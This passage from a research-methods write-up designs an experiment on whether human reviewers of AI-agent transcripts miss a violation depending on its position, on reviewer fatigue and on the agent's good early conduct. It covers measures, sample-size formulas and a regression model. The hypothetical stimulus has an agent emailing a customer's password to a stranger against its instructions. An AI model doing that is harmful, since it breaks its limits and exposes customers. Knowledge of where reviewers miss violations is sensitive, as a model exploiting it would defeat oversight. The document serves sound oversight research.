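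The first defect was a discount rule that left out one group of customers, and 61% of developers found it when its file came first, compared with 36% when it came last. For the second defect, a missing "break" statement, the figures were 52% and 43%, and the difference wasn't significant. The drops of 25 and 9 points don't differ significantly either, so the experiment doesn't establish that position matters more for one kind of defect. The first file was on the screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most developers said that position hadn't affected whether they found the defects, so asking reviewers about order effects can't replace testing for them.

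A version for agents could use a 300-step transcript in which the agent answers 30 unrelated customer requests, with ten steps for each. In one of them, the agent emails a customer's password to a stranger, although its instructions forbid sharing passwords. Because the requests are independent, the researchers can move this one without changing the meaning of the others. They would vary three things:

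- **Position.** The leak occurs in the 8th, 16th or 29th request.
- **Early conduct.** In the first six requests, the agent's work is either excellent or merely adequate. In the excellent version, it might double-check a refund or warn a customer about a scam. Both versions take equally long to read.
- **Response.** Reviewers give either one verdict at the end or a running score after every five requests.

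The good or neutral opening always comes before the leak, even when the leak is early. Step numbers and timestamps have to match the new order, and nothing later in the transcript should mention the leak. Each reviewer should ideally read only one transcript, because anyone who finds a leak will look for another. All reviewers should get the same information about whether they will have to defend their verdict, since expecting to defend it can reduce primacy. Some reviewers should read a version with no violation, to show how often they flag harmless steps.

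| Measure | How to collect it | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Ask for it before mentioning any problems | Gives the total effect of position |
| Detection | Ask reviewers to list any steps that worried them | Separates missing the leak from excusing it |
| Location | Ask for the step number | Separates a real find from a vague suspicion |
| Severity | Point out the leak to everyone and ask how serious it is | Helps identify excuses |
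| Reading time | Record how long each step stays on the screen | Helps identify skimming |

To measure how much reviewers excuse a leak they have noticed, researchers can highlight the leak for an additional group of reviewers as they read. Nearly all of them would notice it, so any remaining effect of position on their ratings would mostly reflect how they weighed it. Comparing the ratings of only those reviewers who found the leak unaided could be misleading, because people who find a late leak may be unusually careful, and careful people may also be stricter.

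### Separating a first impression from fatigue

Varying both the leak's position and the agent's early conduct helps separate the effect of fatigue from that of a first impression, because the two should produce different patterns. The table gives invented detection rates for a leak in the 8th or 29th request.

| Cause of the misses | Neutral opening, early leak | Neutral opening, late leak | Excellent opening, early leak | Excellent opening, late leak |
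|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue only | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| First impression only | 80% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Both, independently | 80% | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Fatigue, made worse by a good impression | 80% | 65% | 80% | 50% |

An experiment with only excellent openings could not distinguish the first row from the last, because late leaks would be harder to find in both. The neutral opening shows how much detection falls when the opening does not make a particularly good impression.

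The reviewers who see the leak highlighted can help distinguish complacency from the effect of a good first impression. If they rate the leak as less serious after an excellent opening, complacency is an unlikely explanation, because they didn't have to find the leak themselves.

### How many reviewers and transcripts

The number of reviewers depends mainly on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates in two groups, the approximate number needed in each group is

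n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. To distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 65%, the formula gives 136 independent reviewers per group, or 408 across the three positions. Each of the 12 combinations of position, early conduct and response could then have 34 reviewers.

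That is enough to compare early and late leaks overall, but not to test whether a good opening widens the gap between them. In the last row of the previous table, detection falls by 15 points after a neutral opening and 30 after an excellent one. Detecting that extra 15-point drop with the same power would take about 279 reviewers in each of the four groups, or 1,116 in total. At an hour per transcript, that is 1,116 hours of reading.

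*First Come First Served* was probably too small to rule out a moderate effect of position on finding the missing "break" statement. Its researchers calculated that they needed 92 participants to detect a 1.5-fold difference in the odds. If half of reviewers find a defect in one position, a 1.5-fold increase in the odds means 60% find it in the other. By the formula above, detecting that difference would take about 770 people.

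More reviewers can't make up for having too few transcripts. A late leak might be easy to miss in one transcript and obvious in another, so an experiment with a single transcript says little about the rest. Suppose detection falls by an average of 15 points when the leak is late, but the size of the fall has a standard deviation of 15 points from one transcript to another. If every transcript appears in both an early-leak and a late-leak version, the approximate numbers are:

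| Number of different transcripts | Reviewers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 8 | 7,200 |
| 12 | 391 |
| 24 | 201 |
| 48 | 162 |

The lab would do much better to write 24 transcripts than to recruit thousands of people to read eight.

If each reviewer reads several transcripts, fewer reviewers are needed, but answers from the same person won't be independent. If everyone reads m transcripts with the leak in the same position, and two answers from the same person have correlation ρ, the number of ratings must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four transcripts each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so each group needs 218 ratings from 55 people instead of 136 ratings from 136 people. In the breast screening trial, the correlation within a batch was only about 0.002, so allowing for batches of 40 raised the required sample by 9%.

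### A simple model of the results

A logistic regression can estimate these effects together. For reviewer i and transcript j, with only early and late leaks included, the model is

log-odds of detection = β₀ + β₁ × late + β₂ × good + β₃ × late × good + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here "late" is 1 for a late leak and 0 for an early one, and "good" is 1 for an excellent opening and 0 for a neutral one. uᵢ allows some reviewers to be better at finding leaks than others, and vⱼ allows leaks to be easier to find in some transcripts. Fatigue should make β₁ negative. If a good first impression makes reviewers miss more leaks, β₂ should be negative when the effect is equal at both positions, and β₃ should be negative when the effect is stronger for late leaks.

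For a typical reviewer and transcript, if detection falls from 80% to 65% after a neutral opening, the odds fall from 4 to about 1.86, so β₁ is the logarithm of 1.86/4, or −0.77. A similar model without the log-odds can predict the overall rating. If the effect of position differs between transcripts, the model also needs a term that lets β₁ vary between them, or the margin of error will usually be too small. The reviewer term works only if reviewers read more than one transcript, since a single yes-or-no answer can't separate a reviewer's ability from chance.

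The researchers should decide beforehand whether to compare detection rates in percentage points or log-odds, because the choice can change the conclusion about β₃. In the row where fatigue and the first impression act independently, detection falls by 15 percentage points after either opening, so the interaction, β₃, is zero. But in log-odds, detection falls by 0.77 after the neutral opening and 0.62 after the excellent one, so β₃ is 0.15.

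Reviewers may also ignore the order they are given. *Does Order Matter?* cites research in which 44.6% of code reviewers did not follow the alphabetical order. The main analysis should still compare people by the version they received, because those who jump to the end may differ from those who read straight through. The reading-time record can then show how many of the reviewers who had the leak late in their transcript also read it late.
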